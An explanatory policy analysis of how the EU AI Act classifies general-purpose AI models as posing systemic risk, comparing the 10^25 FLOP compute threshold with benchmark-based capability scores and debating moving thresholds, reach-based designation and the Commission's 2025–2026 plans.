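The compute threshold and the combined benchmark score can lead to opposite conclusions about a model. The table compares them for three models from the JRC study, with GPT-4o as the reference model.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Combined score | At least GPT-4o's 0.993? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | 0.523 | No |
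| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | No | 1.108 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | 1.827 | Yes |

These models rank in opposite orders on the two measures. DeepSeek-V3 scores much higher than Llama but used less than a tenth of the compute. Three models are too few to show how often the measures disagree, and many developers don't publish the figures needed to check other models.

Of the three benchmark results, those for Llama and DeepSeek-V3 are fairly secure. Llama scores 0.47 below GPT-4o. More than half of that gap comes from GPQA-diamond, a difficult science test on which Llama scored eight points lower, and most of the rest comes from programming. Random noise of 2.5 points on every benchmark would change the gap between two models by about 0.18, so it would rarely put Llama above GPT-4o and almost never put DeepSeek-V3 below it. Qwen's lead over GPT-4o is only 0.115, and the same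 noise would reverse it about one time in four.

The disagreement also depends on where the thresholds are set. All three models fall well short of o1-preview's score of 2.792. If the EU used o1-preview as the reference and raised the compute threshold to 10^26 FLOP, none of the three would qualify under either measure.

Suppose the EU had adopted the score with GPT-4o as the reference. Meta would have to notify the Commission about Llama because of its compute, but could cite the score of 0.523 to argue for an exception. DeepSeek would have to notify the Commission about its model because of the score. Without an official score, DeepSeek could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report, and the Commission would have to find the model, test it and justify a designation. Adopting a benchmark would therefore move much of the work from the Commission to the provider.

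### Who pays for each kind of error

A regulator can classify a model as posing systemic risk when it does not (a false alarm) or fail to classify one that does (a miss). If the JRC scores were right and GPT-4o were a sensible reference, the compute threshold would produce a false alarm for Llama and a miss for DeepSeek-V3.

A false alarm mostly harms the provider, which has to carry out all the extra duties. It may also harm European customers if the provider releases the model later or not at all.

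Too many false alarms can also make real danger harder to notice, because they use up the AI Office's time. Suppose 60 models exceed the threshold but only 15 pose systemic risk. If the Office's safety team of 38 people divided its time equally among the 60, the equivalent of fewer than ten people would be working on those 15.

When a model that poses systemic risk is not classified as such, most of the harm falls on the public, since an attack or accident may hurt people who have never used the model. Companies that build products on it are also at risk, because they may assume that its provider has done safety work that nobody required. Competitors are put at a disadvantage too, because a developer just above the threshold has to pay for evaluations and security while a rival that trained an equally capable model more efficiently does not.

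The Act makes false alarms easier to correct than missed models. A provider whose model is wrongly classified has good reason to complain, and it can argue for an exception or, after a designation, request a reassessment. The provider of a missed model has no reason to draw attention to it, so someone else has to notice the model and persuade either the Commission or 31 members of the scientific panel. Members of the public can suffer from a miss, but Article 52 gives them no way to ask for a classification.

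This is a reason to prefer a threshold that catches somewhat too many models, as long as the Commission deals with exceptions quickly. If the Commission took a year to decide, a provider might have paid for most of the safety work before learning that its model was exempt.

### Whether reach alone can be enough

Lawyers can read the Act either way on whether a widely used but mediocre model can have systemic risk. The narrow reading relies on Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk by reference to high-impact capabilities. The definition, as reproduced in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024), mentions reach only after capabilities, as one way such a risk can affect the EU market. On this reading, having many users can make a capable model's risk systemic, but it can't replace the capabilities.

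The wide reading relies on the words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b). If reach alone could never be enough, those words would have little purpose, and courts are generally reluctant to treat part of a law as meaningless. The user criteria in Annex XIII and the Commission's published answers support this reading, and Recital 111 presents reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities.

However, Recital 111 only partly supports the wide reading. Its sentence about reach begins by saying that systemic risks "result from particularly high capabilities". The recital also suggests that the thresholds for high-impact capabilities could account for how many users a model may affect, which would make reach part of the capability test instead of an alternative to it. Courts can use a recital to help interpret an article, but not to override it.

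The difference would matter for a company that moved 40 million European users to a cheap model two years behind the frontier. The Commission could designate that model under the wide reading, but not under the narrow one, however biased the model's answers were. The JRC's experts on reach took a middle position, proposing that a high user count be a relevant but not sufficient factor in the assessment.

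The definition better supports the narrow reading, but the wide one makes better sense of Article 51(1)(b). The EU's courts have not had to choose between them because the Commission has not yet designated any models. The Commission would take a considerable legal risk if its first designation relied on reach alone. It would be safer to start with a popular model that also had some unusual strength, such as the ability to work for a long time without supervision.

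### Whether the bar should move with the frontier

Hobbhahn and colleagues want the capability threshold to rise as the most advanced models improve, even though some older models would then lose their systemic-risk classification. The threshold could also fall in theory, but they consider this unlikely because models keep getting better.

The Act's wording supports updating the reference over time, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. A permanent reference would also leave the AI Office with far too many models to examine closely, because newer models have overtaken GPT-4o so quickly.

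The European Commission also says in its 2024 questions and answers that the group of models with systemic risk may change because of "potential societal adaptation". An ability that was alarming when only one model had it may be manageable two years later, for example because people have learned to recognise AI-written fraud, or because companies have used better models to fix the software flaws that the older one could exploit.

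Adaptation helps more with some risks than with others. A software company can sometimes release a fix within days, whereas developing a vaccine and giving it to millions of people takes much longer. If a model could help a beginner make a dangerous pathogen in 2025, it can still do so in 2027. It may even be more dangerous by then, because users can give it better tools and, if its developer has published the parameters, fine-tune it.

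A moving threshold could also remove models from the systemic-risk class quickly. Suppose the EU set the threshold 10 points below the best model on Epoch AI's capabilities index, where the top score rises by about 14 points a year. A model that led the index on its release day would fall below the threshold in less than nine months. The provider might then reduce the model's security and stop testing it while millions of people were still using it. An attacker needs only a model capable enough for the attack, and would probably prefer an older one with weak safeguards to a newer one with strong ones.

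Supporters of a moving threshold can reply that the extra duties achieve little for an old model whose parameters are already public, since nobody can recall every copy. This is a fair point about open models, but it doesn't apply to models that run only on the provider's computers.

The best solution is probably a moving bar for general capability and fixed limits for a few dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with biological weapons. A model would then leave the higher tier only after it had fallen behind the frontier and passed the relevant safety tests. The law makes this difficult because even a designated model must have capabilities or an impact "equivalent" to those of models with high-impact capabilities, so a provider could argue that a model far behind the frontier no longer qualifies. The Commission could answer that the model's potential harm is still equivalent, but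 no court has tested that argument.

The compute threshold has the opposite problem, because it stays fixed unless the Commission changes it. A model trained in 2024 with 2 × 10^25 FLOP still exceeds it, however far the frontier has moved. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove the presumption for that model. The Commission could still designate it, but would have to justify doing so.

### Whether to raise the compute threshold

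Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has since joined the scientific panel, was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut the classification. It is unclear how such a rebuttal would differ from the exception that Article 52 already allows.

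Bertuzzi also reported that the Commission preferred to change the threshold by delegated act and keep the issue out of its wider reform of EU digital rules. It planned to inform member states at a meeting in September 2025.

The economic case for raising the threshold has become stronger. In its 2024 answers, the European Commission said that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were developing models with systemic risk. As chips improve, the same compute costs less, so smaller companies can reach 10^25 FLOP with models that are far behind the frontier. In 2025, the JRC's experts on compute had already recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

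The main objection to a higher threshold is that it would still miss capable models that fall below the current one. DeepSeek-V3 is already below 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^26 would also exclude more capable models that used, say, 5 × 10^25. Under Article 51, the Commission is to consider both "algorithmic improvements" and "increased hardware efficiency". Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because developers need less compute to reach a given level of capability, while cheaper hardware is a reason to raise it, because more companies can use a lot of compute.

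The disagreement over whether to raise or lower the compute threshold is partly about its purpose. A threshold meant to pick out the few largest training runs should rise as those runs grow, while one meant to catch every model above a certain level of ability should fall as training becomes more efficient. Article 51's instruction that thresholds should "reflect the state of the art" fits the first purpose better. But a regulator that raised the compute threshold without adopting a capability test would wrongly classify fewer models as posing systemic risk and miss more of the models that do pose it.

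The Commission's priorities for 2026 suggest that it might do just that. LexisNexis, citing an internal note seen by MLex, reported in February that the review of the compute threshold was a priority but that work on the criteria for systemic risk was "de-prioritised". This work is presumably a delegated act on Annex XIII, and it was uncertain whether it would have to wait until 2027. MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* lists the procedural rules for general-purpose models as another priority, and the Commission finished those in time for the start of enforcement.

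In April, according to Bertuzzi, the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, despite requests from experts and national governments. It does not seem to have adopted a delegated act on the threshold by early December.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold will stay in force until at least March 2027 unless an act is already before Parliament and the Council or both institutions give up their right to object.
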